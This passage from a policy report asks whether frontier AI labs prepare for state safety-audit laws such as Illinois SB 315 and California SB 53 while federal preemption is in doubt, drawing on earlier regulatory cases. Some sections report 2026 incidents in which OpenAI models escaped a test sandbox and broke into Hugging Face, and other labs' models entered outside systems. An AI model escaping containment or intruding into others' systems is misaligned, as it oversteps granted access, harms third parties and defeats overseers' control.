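The companies that build wind farms are often not the ones that have to meet the requirement. The closest equivalent in AI may therefore be an audit firm deciding whether to hire frontier safety specialists before Illinois requires anyone to use them. A developer could prepare fully and still find that the auditors had waited to hire. Auditors do have more alternative sources of income than wind farms, such as helping companies with European rules.

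More recent work on European carbon pricing supports the same conclusion. Dolls, Link and colleagues (2026) report that firms that consider climate policy credible are far more willing to invest than firms that do not, and that this difference is larger than the full effect of the carbon price. Firms that trust the policy may also be more eager to cut emissions for other reasons, so credibility may not explain the whole difference.

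### Food companies and Vermont's labels

Vermont's Act 120, signed in May 2014, required labels on packaged food if genetically engineered material made up more than 0.9% of its weight. The duty began on July 1, 2016, and food companies had six more months to sell food already distributed, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Vermont GMO Labeling Law*. They therefore had more than two years to prepare.

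Industry groups sued within weeks of the signing of Vermont's GMO labeling law and argued that it unconstitutionally burdened speech, according to Vermont Public's *Food industry sues to block Vermont GMO labeling law* (2014). A federal judge declined to block the law in 2015, but an appeal was still pending the following spring. The House of Representatives passed a bill to displace state labeling laws in July 2015, and the Senate narrowly rejected it in March 2016, according to The National Law Review's *Vermont Leads Nation Requiring GMO Labeling* (2016).

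General Mills, Mars and Kellogg then all announced GMO labels within about a week, even though they still thought labelling was a bad idea, according to *How little Vermont got big food companies to label GMOs* (Charles and Aubrey, 2016). Campbell Soup had made its announcement in January.

Vermont has only about 0.2% of the US population, but food companies could not easily print packages just for Vermont because they would have had to control where every box went. They therefore had to consider changing the labels on all their nationally distributed products (The National Law Review, *"GMO" Labeling Food Fight*). FDLI (2016), a membership body for food and drug lawyers, described national labelling as a way to get some certainty, given how long it takes to change the packaging of thousands of products, but warned that companies that did this might have to change their labels again if Congress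 acted.

President Obama signed a federal labelling law on July 29 that immediately displaced Vermont's Act 120 and a 2004 Vermont law on labelling seeds, according to VTDigger's *Obama signs into law new federal food labeling requirements* (2016). Vermont stopped enforcing Act 120 on August 2, according to the Office of the Vermont Attorney General's *GE Food Labeling Rule* (2020).

The federal law gave the Department of Agriculture two years to write its rules, and federal labels did not become compulsory until January 2022. For more than five years, companies had neither a state nor a federal duty to label. The FRONTIER Act as introduced could leave a similar gap. The federal rules used the word "bioengineered", so companies that had printed Vermont's wording had to change it if they wanted to comply with a written label.

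The Vermont case is better evidence of late preparation than of early preparation. Most of the companies publicly committed to labelling only after the Senate had rejected the bill most likely to spare them the requirement, about three and a half months before the law took effect. That fits Bernanke's prediction that firms waiting for the same news will all invest at about the same time. But the companies may have started work much earlier, and FDLI noted that some had begun labelling without announcing it. The evidence consists mainly of company statements, with no count of labelled products and no comparison with similar companies facing a law that was not in legal doubt.

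Some companies prepared for the state law while supporting a federal one. Campbell's called the state-by-state approach "incomplete, impractical, and costly to implement" and backed mandatory national labels, according to JD Supra's *Vermont Act 120 and Beyond*. A national rule can help a company that has already paid for labels by making its competitors take on the same expense.

Some GMO labels outlasted the Vermont law that prompted them. Vermont's Attorney General, William Sorrell, said many companies were now disclosing genetically modified ingredients and he hoped they would continue, according to Food Engineering's *Vermont will not enforce GMO labeling law*. Gary Hirshberg, who chaired a campaign for labelling, made a similar point in World Grain's *U.S. president signs GMO labeling bill into law*. Neither said how many products had the labels.

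### Mercury limits for power plants

The EPA's Mercury and Air Toxics Standards, published in 2012, set limits that most coal plants had to meet by April 2015, though states could grant an extra year. On June 29, 2015, the Supreme Court held in *Michigan v. EPA* that the agency should have considered cost before deciding to regulate. By then, most plants had already complied or were close to complying. A lower court later left the rule in force while the EPA corrected its reasoning, so a plant that had delayed compliance in the hope that the Supreme Court would reject the rule would have gained little.

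Plants prepared without being sure that the rule would survive. *Policy Uncertainty in the Market for Coal Electricity* estimates that the perceived chance of enforcement fell as low as 43%. At that chance, a company in the worked example about the Illinois audit with no other use for its preparation would start early only if starting late made preparing at least 2.3 times as expensive. Lateness could plausibly be that expensive for a coal plant, which could not legally keep running without controls and faced federal penalties of up to $37,500 a day.

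The 43% is a model's estimate of plant owners' beliefs, inferred from their decisions to install equipment or close rather than reported in a survey. Because it is derived from those decisions, the figure is not independent proof that owners prepared despite serious doubt. A related paper by Zhang uses the same kinds of decisions to estimate how these beliefs changed from year to year.

The model also suggests that doubt does not always reduce compliance. Settling the matter early would have increased generators' profits by $1.39 billion, but also the cost of pollution by $0.65 billion to $1.78 billion. Some owners who feared the rule may have cleaned up or closed plants they would have kept running unchanged if they had known it would fall.

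Coal plant closures make the compliance record harder to interpret. Zhang explains that economists disagree about whether cheap natural gas or air pollution rules did more to cause them. An owner who closed a plant because gas was cheap was not preparing for the mercury rule, even though the plant no longer emitted mercury.

### Carmakers and German power companies

In July 2019 Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen agreed with California to reduce emissions from their new cars nationwide by about 3.7% a year from model year 2022 to 2026. Two months later the Trump administration revoked the state's authority to set its own greenhouse gas standards for cars. The four companies kept to the deal, and in 2020 they and Volvo signed binding contracts.

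In return, California offered the carmakers easier terms than the federal standards then in force, though stricter ones than the administration wanted. The carmakers plan new models years ahead and could also expect a later president to restore the state's authority, which happened in 2022. The deal is therefore partly an example of companies bargaining for a more predictable duty instead of preparing for the existing one.

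Their competitors General Motors, Toyota and Fiat Chrysler supported the administration in court, and General Motors changed sides only after Joe Biden won the 2020 election. Both groups faced the same law and the same politics, so legal doubt alone cannot explain why they chose differently. The Justice Department also opened an antitrust inquiry into the four companies that had signed, and closed it in February 2020 without bringing a case.

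German power companies faced a different kind of doubt. Hoffmann, Trautmann and Hamprecht (2009), in *Regulatory Uncertainty*, studied companies that produced 80% of Germany's electricity under the European Union's carbon market. The companies did not know how strict the market's future rules would be, but the study does not suggest that they expected the EU to abolish it. They were like an AI developer that is sure it will be audited but does not know what the auditor will check.

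These companies did not always postpone investment. Hoffmann and colleagues give three motives for investing: securing resources ahead of competitors, making better use of what the company already had, and relieving pressure from society. A summary from the journal's publisher, *Uncertain climate regulations* (2009), adds that firms often invested sooner if they expected to benefit from moving before their competitors. Because this work is a case study, it can show why some companies invested early, but not how much each motive increased their investment.

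### Why some companies prepared and others waited

The table compares the four American cases in which companies had to buy equipment, build capacity or change a product. It leaves out the carmakers, which negotiated new terms, and the German companies, whose duty was not under threat.

| Case | Lawful way to put off the main cost | Use of the investment if the duty fell | What companies did |
|---|---|---|---|
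| Clean Air Interstate Rule | Buy permits or cleaner coal | Limited: fewer permits needed under the older program | Delayed scrubbers where doubt was greatest |
| State renewable requirements | Build nothing, or build in another state | Limited, unless neighbouring states would buy the power | Invested less in states with a past repeal |
| Vermont labels | Stop selling affected food in Vermont | Some: customers had asked for the information | Several large companies labelled nationally, most announcing it late |
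| Mercury limits | An extension of up to a year | Little | Mostly complied before the Supreme Court ruled |

The clearest difference among these cases is whether companies had a cheap and lawful way to wait. Coal plants that delayed scrubbers could use permits to comply in the meantime, and investors in renewable energy could build in a more reliable state. Plants covered by the mercury rule had no permits to buy, and food companies could avoid relabelling only by withdrawing products from Vermont.

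Lead time matters mainly relative to when a court is expected to rule. Scrubbers take up to two years to install, but the appeals court ruled more than a year before the stricter permit rule began, and plants that were late could still buy permits. Owners covered by the mercury rule could not count on a ruling before the deadline, and the Supreme Court ruled ten weeks after it.

Vermont's duty was more expensive to meet for companies that sold a single product nationwide. But once a company had redesigned a package for Vermont, printing it for every state was simpler than keeping two versions.

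The effects of public commitments and rivals' conduct are harder to assess. Campbell's announcement came two months before its competitors' announcements and may have reassured them that customers would not object. Alternatively, all of the companies may have been reacting to the Senate vote. The carmakers show that competitors can also take different approaches, at least for a while. With so few cases and several conditions changing at once, nobody can say how much each condition contributed.

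### How closely frontier labs fit

The 13% figure from the coal study should not be applied to AI. The working paper assumed that a scrubber cost $319 per kilowatt of capacity, or about $160 million for a 500-megawatt plant. An Illinois audit requires no equipment on that scale, and a large developer is more constrained by expert time than by money.

A developer with high revenue can also skip the audit and pay the fine, much as coal plants bought permits, although buying permits was legal. FDLI considered it risky for food companies to ignore Vermont's law because officials might watch a deliberate violator more closely. The same would be true of a developer that openly skipped its audit.

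Like food packaging, a frontier developer's safety framework is the same everywhere. The developer cannot have an auditor examine only its conduct in Illinois, and leaving a state with almost 4% of the US population would be much harder for it than leaving Vermont would be for a food company. The costs differ, however, because a food company had to relabel thousands of products for one state, while a developer needs one annual audit however many states it serves.

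AI companies' short product cycles weaken the comparison with carmakers. A carmaker has to choose an engine years before selling the car, so it gains a lot from settling the rules early. A frontier developer can change how it tests models between releases. It also gains less from detailed preparation for a particular model, which may be out of date by the time an auditor arrives. Its methods of keeping records and giving auditors secure access will stay useful longer, because it can use them for every later model.

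Illinois names no auditing standard, and the lack of a settled one is the biggest difference from the cases where companies prepared. Vermont told food companies what to print, and the EPA gave power plants numerical limits. An AI developer could prepare carefully and still disagree with its auditor about what counts as adequate evidence. The German companies are a better guide here. When they saw an advantage in moving first or could build on what they already had, they invested without knowing the final rules.

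There are also far fewer frontier developers than food companies or power plants, and a small group can agree on a common approach more easily than a large industry. But the carmakers faced an antitrust inquiry, though it led to no action, so developers that want to agree on audit terms should probably work through an open standards process and get legal advice first.

Copying the food companies' timing would be risky for a developer. The food companies could wait for the Senate because they already had packaging suppliers and knew what wording the label required. A developer that followed the same timing would commit to the Illinois audit in mid-September 2027, leaving three and a half months to find an auditor, agree on a standard and arrange secure access.

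## What frontier labs did while the state duties were in doubt

By December 2026, no frontier developer had publicly announced an auditor under the Illinois law that will require one. OpenAI and Anthropic had supported that law. Google and Meta had asked for federal preemption of state AI laws in 2025, and xAI had taken no public position on California's SB 53 when it became law. Companies' lobbying is much easier to trace than their preparation because they publish very little about their compliance work.

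### OpenAI's change of position

In a March 2025 submission on the government's planned AI strategy, OpenAI's head of global affairs asked the White House for relief from state law (Lehane, 2025). He proposed that developers who cooperated voluntarily with the Commerce Department should get liability protections, including preemption of state rules on the security of frontier models. His example was SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed an audit duty had the governor not vetoed it the previous September. He acknowledged in a footnote that preemption would need an act of Congress.

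That proposal would have replaced developers' binding state duties with an optional federal arrangement. A company that expected Congress to adopt it had little reason to prepare for a state audit.

By mid-2026 OpenAI accepted that binding federal duties should come before preemption. In its policy agenda of June 3, OpenAI (2026) backed SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, and supported preempting state laws on the same risks once a comprehensive federal framework was in place. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), an annotated edition of OpenAI's blueprint for that framework, summarises the plan as writing the state laws into federal law and then preempting the states. Under the plan, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would evaluate the most capable models.

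OpenAI calls this "reverse federalism". Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* describes it as a backup that the company adopted because the industry's push for favourable federal legislation was foundering. If that is right, the poor prospects for a federal statute changed OpenAI's behaviour, but the visible change was in its lobbying.

The company still wanted limits on what states could demand. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) listed three elements that states should copy from one another: published safety frameworks with risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. He opposed having states manage national security risks or carry out highly technical reviews. The Illinois audit fits those limits because it checks compliance and doesn't require the state to test models. Lehane also called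 the House proposals from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan "a productive step forward", although their June draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years.

OpenAI asked for stronger state rules after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. By August 22 it wanted California to amend SB 53 to expand the law's safeguards, according to *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026). One duty it had advocated in the state was to promptly notify in writing any organisation whose security a model bypassed without permission during development or testing, if the model materially accessed, altered or destroyed protected systems or confidential information.

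On September 9, OpenAI's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) called for mandatory national safety requirements and urged Congress to pass them before it adjourned. It also endorsed four California bills, including SB 813 on verification organizations and AB 1405 on auditors. Governor Newsom signed those two the same day, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory safety rules after rogue agent incidents*. The legislature had already passed all four bills, so OpenAI's endorsement cannot have helped them pass.

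Lehane wrote that OpenAI had not endorsed some of these bills before but had reconsidered because of a recent jump in AI capabilities. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* reports that the company had lobbied against some of them. OpenAI still preferred that Congress require technical assessments, but now thought California could set the rules for assessors in the meantime. It also supported independent audits in a bill before the Massachusetts legislature. If that bill passes, a second state will require an audit, and developers will have another reason to build the capacity for audits.

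The political spending of OpenAI's executives fits less well with the company's support for state laws. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) names OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as the biggest donor to Leading the Future, a political action committee that campaigns for policies friendly to the AI industry, and reports that people also consider Lehane a force behind it. The committee campaigned against Alex Bores, the main sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, when he ran for Congress. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI complained that it was attacking politicians for proposing policies that OpenAI had begun to endorse.

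Brockman's donations do not establish what OpenAI as a company wants. But a state legislator thinking of sponsoring an audit bill might worry more about a well-funded opponent than about the company's policy papers.

### OpenAI's framework for California and Europe

OpenAI (2026) announced its Frontier Governance Framework on May 28, 2026, almost five months after SB 53 took effect. Its older Preparedness Framework could have served as the required document until then, so the company was not necessarily late.

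OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the company's framework under SB 53 and its public summary under the European Union's code of practice. It uses California's figures of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but it also covers harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections, which is in the European code but not in California's definition of catastrophic risk. OpenAI would still need much of the document for Europe if Congress or a court overturned the California law.

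The framework does not name New York or Illinois, although it refers to "frontier safety laws in relevant jurisdictions". Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* therefore overstates its scope by describing it as expressly designed for all three states. Because the three laws are worded similarly, the framework may still meet most of New York's and Illinois's requirements.

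An Illinois auditor could check several of its commitments against records. OpenAI promises to:

- run a set of evaluations before it deploys a covered model;
- withhold a model if the remaining risk is above acceptable levels;
- assess the framework at least once every 12 months;
- publish material changes, with a justification, within 30 days.

Other passages would give the auditor much less to check. OpenAI "may" ask outside experts for help, and its risk assessments "may" take place throughout a model's life. If OpenAI released a model that no outsider had tested, an auditor would struggle to call that a deviation from the framework. This flexibility is useful to OpenAI whether or not state laws survive, so the wording is not evidence that the company had preemption in mind.

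The framework also shows part of the company's capacity to comply. It makes one legal entity, OpenAI OpCo LLC, responsible for complying with SB 53. The legal team oversees changes, and a board committee on safety and security reviews the material ones. Outside auditors already examine OpenAI's information security for SOC 2 Type II reports, which cover whether a company's controls worked over a period of time. Staff who have been through those audits know how to keep evidence and give outsiders confidential access. That experience would help in Illinois, although an information security auditor may know little about testing for biological risks.

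OpenAI has agreements with the US and British governments' AI testing bodies. METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, published independent reports on the Hugging Face attack in August. An Illinois audit does not replace this kind of external evaluation. OpenAI has not said how many people work on state compliance, and its framework names no auditor to check whether the company follows it.

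### Anthropic's framework and the Illinois amendments

Anthropic opposed the 2025 moratorium. In June of that year, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in the *New York Times* that a ten-year ban on state rules was too blunt and that Congress should set a federal transparency standard. Anthropic then endorsed SB 53. Its *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) explains that the company had long wanted a federal framework but also thought developers should disclose how they manage catastrophic risks.

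Anthropic published that compliance framework on December 19, 2025, eight days after the president's executive order against state AI laws and thirteen days before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic was the first major AI company to detail its plans before the law took effect, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The framework describes how Anthropic evaluates the risks of cyberattacks, biological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control, and how it would respond to a safety incident.

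The date shows that the order did not stop Anthropic from preparing, but it is weak evidence about whether legal uncertainty delays preparation. Anthropic had probably done most of the writing before the order, and neither Congress nor a court was likely to remove California's duty within thirteen days.

Anthropic's work on SB 315 is more revealing. Both the company and OpenAI testified in favour of the bill, according to Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026). Amendments then addressed concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the nonprofit Secure AI and the state's emergency agency. They clarified who could act as an auditor, what the audit should cover and how to protect confidential information, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. To comment on those details, somebody at Anthropic had to think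 about what an auditor would do inside the company, but a lobbyist could do that before the safety staff had put any records in order.

Lawmakers also moved the starting date from 2027 to 2028, giving developers another year to prepare before they had to contract with anyone. The CBS report does not identify who asked for the delay.

Anthropic's political spending matches its position on state laws more closely than OpenAI executives' donations match theirs. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI regulation. The group opposes preempting state laws without strong federal safeguards. If its candidates win, state duties may be more likely to survive.

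### The pledges on embedded evaluators

On September 12, 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay on slowing the industry down. In it he committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, people from outside organisations who work inside the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match the commitment. Elon Musk praised the essay, but his praise does not commit xAI to embedded evaluators.

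To keep these promises, the two companies would have to work out how to let outsiders see secret material safely, a problem that an Illinois audit also raises. They would need security checks, written terms, and engineers with time to answer questions. All of this would be reusable capacity, since the companies made the promises for reasons other than state law.

An embedded evaluator would not automatically qualify as an Illinois auditor, because it might test models instead of checking compliance, or have a financial interest in the developer, such as shares. The public record does not show how far either company had carried out its pledge by December.

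### Google, Meta and xAI

Google asked for federal preemption in the same 2025 consultation as OpenAI, according to TechTarget's *Google, OpenAI target state laws in AI action plan*. Its position on the three frontier laws is less clear. Google belongs to CCIA, an industry group that opposed SB 315 along with NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says the groups objected because certified auditors, auditing methods and accepted safety standards were lacking. It argues that the delay until 2028 gives everyone enough time to develop them.

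That answer is partly convincing, but it assumes companies and auditors will use the time to prepare. If both wait to see whether the law survives, the same shortage could exist at the end of 2027. Google's membership in CCIA also does not prove that the company agreed with the group about this bill, since trade groups often lobby on issues their members disagree about.

Meta has opposed state frontier laws more consistently. Future of Life Institute's *Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025), part of a comparison of AI companies, reports that Meta lobbied against California's SB 1047 in 2024. In 2025, Meta opposed New York's RAISE Act through CCIA, Tech:NYC and the AI Alliance. It also advocated federal preemption, arguing that differing state laws would make compliance harder and hinder innovation.

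Meta has put money into state politics as well. In September 2025 it launched the American Technology Excellence Project, a political action committee that backs state candidates sympathetic to the AI industry. This gives Meta a way to prevent new duties without relying on Congress.

xAI, which is now part of Musk's company SpaceX, has a more mixed history. Musk supported SB 1047 in 2024, but the Future of Life Institute found no public position from xAI on SB 53 a year later. The company's suit against Colorado concerned a law on discrimination by AI systems, so it does not show what xAI thinks of safety audits. Little public information connects its political spending with the frontier laws.

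All three companies had published policies on severe risks, which METR included in its comparison, and SB 53 requires any large developer among them to publish a framework. Less is publicly documented about how they adapted their policies to that law. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that their leaders signed the White House accord along with those of OpenAI and Anthropic. None of the three had publicly named an auditor under the accord or for Illinois.

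The public response to the FRONTIER Act adds little evidence. *What They're Saying*, a July collection of favourable reactions from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, quotes policy groups and researchers but no frontier developer. A sponsor chooses whom to quote, so the developers' absence does not mean they opposed the bill. The auditing institute AVERI welcomed the bill and asked Congress not to preempt state laws until their federal replacements were ready.

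### Compliance with California's law so far

SB 53 had been in force for eleven months by December 2026, and no court had publicly found that a developer had broken it, though there had been at least one accusation. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards against misaligned behaviour. The group argued that OpenAI's own framework required those safeguards for a model with such strong cyber capabilities. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods.

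Auditors will need to settle what a framework means before they examine the records. In this dispute, OpenAI and its critic could agree on every test the company ran and still disagree about whether it had complied.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, raised much broader complaints in November, and the state sued on the 16th. His office had already subpoenaed OpenAI around the end of September as part of an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) says the department was also monitoring the wider AI industry's compliance with California law.

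According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the state alleges that OpenAI failed to secure and monitor its tests, creating a public nuisance and violating the Unfair Competition Law. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the attack one of 80 known incidents. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports his claim that the attack was entirely foreseeable because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI responded that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab had found, and said it had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

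Neither CBS nor the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) mentions a claim under SB 53. The state may have chosen other laws because SB 53 provides for fines, while the state wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and surrender profits. The choice does not show that OpenAI complied with SB 53.

OpenAI's framework could become relevant to the dispute because its listed security measures include running models in a sandbox, or isolated environment, with outgoing connections restricted by default. The models that attacked Hugging Face got out of such an environment, so California could argue that OpenAI had not properly implemented the measure. OpenAI could reply that it promised only to use a sandbox, not to prevent every escape. It could also question whether the framework applied to both models, since one was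 unreleased and the document covers internal use only "in some cases".

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did, according to Bonta's account in cash.ch's *Kalifornien verklagt OpenAI wegen Hacking-Attacken*. A company preparing for the New York and Illinois laws can have a 72-hour reporting procedure in place and still miss incidents because it isn't monitoring its models closely enough.

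The suit should also make companies less confident that California will enforce its laws lightly. The state's attorney general sued even though California has a large financial interest in the industry. An August report cited by the Los Angeles Times found that the state had attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, with half linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, one of which is the defendant.

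### Backing an audit without being ready for one

A company can sincerely support SB 315 and still be unable to pass an audit. When OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the bill in May 2026, the audit was more than a year and a half away. They could help shape its terms and encourage a similar federal rule before spending much on records or auditors. According to NDTV, critics close to the White House argued instead that such companies seek rules that protect their dominance and raise smaller rivals' costs.

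That criticism does not fit the Illinois audit very well. Shaw Local reported that Jeremy Kudon's American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups, told legislators that audits would be expensive for companies with few or no lawyers, but the duty applies only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The audit requirement could still disadvantage a fast-growing company that has just crossed that threshold and has fewer compliance staff than OpenAI.

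Opposition to a law is equally poor evidence of how ready a lab is. Meta has to follow SB 53 even if it opposes the law, and it could have excellent test records while lobbying to remove the duty to disclose them. The incentives described earlier suggest it would have some reason to keep quiet about those records.

Legislators also had to judge whether auditors were ready. TechNet, a group of technology executives, objected that Illinois would make private firms reach "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. According to CBS News, the House sponsor, Daniel Didech, said legislative staff and a working group had found small specialist firms and large international accounting firms that could do the work. This is evidence that a market was developing, but Didech named no firm in that account, and a firm that could do one audit might not have the staff to do five at once.

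### Whether preparation followed the odds

If doubt about preemption delays preparation, the labs' work should have slowed after the December 2025 executive order and sped up after Democrats won Congress in November 2026. The table lists the labs' main visible steps alongside the events that changed the prospects of state law.

| Period | Prospects for state duties | What labs visibly did |
|---|---|---|
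| March to November 2025 | The Senate rejects a moratorium; supporters try again | OpenAI and Google seek preemption; Anthropic backs SB 53 |
| December 2025 | The president orders action against state laws | Anthropic publishes its Californian framework |
| January to June 2026 | Utah's bill dies; the House drafts a three-year freeze | Anthropic and OpenAI back the Illinois audit; OpenAI publishes its framework |
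| July to October 2026 | The FRONTIER Act would set a ceiling | OpenAI backs stronger rules; OpenAI and Anthropic promise embedded evaluators |
| November 2026 | Democrats win Congress; Trahan proposes a floor | No Illinois auditor announced |

The labs' visible activity does not follow the predicted pattern. Much of it came between the order and the election, when a federal ceiling still looked possible. But most of these steps were public statements, which cost far less than an audit. Duties already in force required the framework documents, so the companies could not easily delay them. The period after the election is too short to tell whether preparation sped up, because a company that decided in November to hire an auditor might not sign a contract for months.

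The lack of an announced auditor is also weak evidence of delay. Even a company certain the law would survive might have done nothing visible by December, since a company that needs a year to arrange an audit could still wait until January 1, 2027 to start. Early 2027 will be more informative, because a company that needs a year will then have to start or risk being late.

The theory also predicts that companies will leave state-specific work until last. OpenAI's framework fits this prediction, since it covers California and Europe but does not name New York or Illinois. However, due dates also explain this pattern. When OpenAI published the framework, California's and Europe's duties had begun, while New York's were seven months away and Illinois's framework duty was nineteen months away. The most clearly state-specific item is the annual disclosure statement that Illinois requires. National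 Law Review dates that requirement to January 2027, so no statement was due in 2026.

Anthropic's framework fits the prediction less well. Although the company already had a general safety policy, it wrote a separate document for one state's law. Much of the content would be useful elsewhere, but Anthropic evidently did not wait for the federal position to become clearer before writing it.

A third test would compare labs that have European duties with labs that don't, since a lab without them would have fewer uses for the same capacity and more reason to wait. But none of the five companies is clearly free of those duties, because the EU's AI Act binds even providers that reject the voluntary code of practice.

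OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The two companies with the best-documented preparation for SB 53 are among the full signatories, as the theory would predict. But Google also signed in full, and its state-specific preparation is about as hard to see as Meta's. Comparing five companies that also differ in size, products and politics cannot isolate the effect of European law.

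### Other reasons the labs had to prepare

European duties are a strong alternative explanation for the framework documents. Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* identifies the EU rules for general-purpose models as the closest legislation to SB 53 and advises companies to consider the two together. The European Commission's power to fine providers of those models was due to begin in August 2026, about two months after OpenAI published its framework. OpenAI might have written much the same document at the same time without a California law.

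EU rules are a weaker explanation for audits, because they do not require an Illinois-style compliance audit. If a lab hires an auditor in 2027, the Illinois law or the White House accord will be a more likely cause than the EU rules.

Customers and investors may have pushed companies in the same direction. The Standard reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public in 2026. Companies commonly strengthen their internal controls before going public, and large business customers ask suppliers about security. OpenAI's security certificates serve those customers regardless of state law. The public record does not show whether investors or customers asked any lab for an audit of its safety framework, so this explanation is plausible but largely untested.

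The incidents of 2026 gave labs another reason to act. Models from Anthropic, Google and Meta also got into other companies' systems during tests, according to cash.ch. OpenAI cited the Hugging Face attack when it announced stronger safeguards, and it called for a tougher SB 53 and mandatory federal rules within two months of the attack. Given the order of events, the incidents are a better explanation for those changes than anything that happened to preemption over the summer.

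The incidents cannot explain what the companies did earlier. Anthropic published its framework seven months before the attack on Hugging Face became public, and both companies supported the Illinois audit in May. Representative Erin Houchin cited that week's escape of an AI system when she and her colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026), but they had developed the bill from a draft released in June. The incident may therefore have won the bill support without having prompted it.

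Public evidence is not enough to separate the effect of preemption doubt from the effects of European law, commercial pressure and the incidents. Companies can use the same secure access, test records and outside reviews to comply with state or European law and to respond to commercial pressure or the incidents, and they rarely explain which purpose justified the cost. Dated contracts with auditors, hiring plans, and budgets from before and after the executive order would be much more informative. A contract clause that let a developer cancel its audit if Congress preempted the Illinois law would be especially good evidence, since the developer would have no reason to ask for that clause because of European rules or customers' demands.
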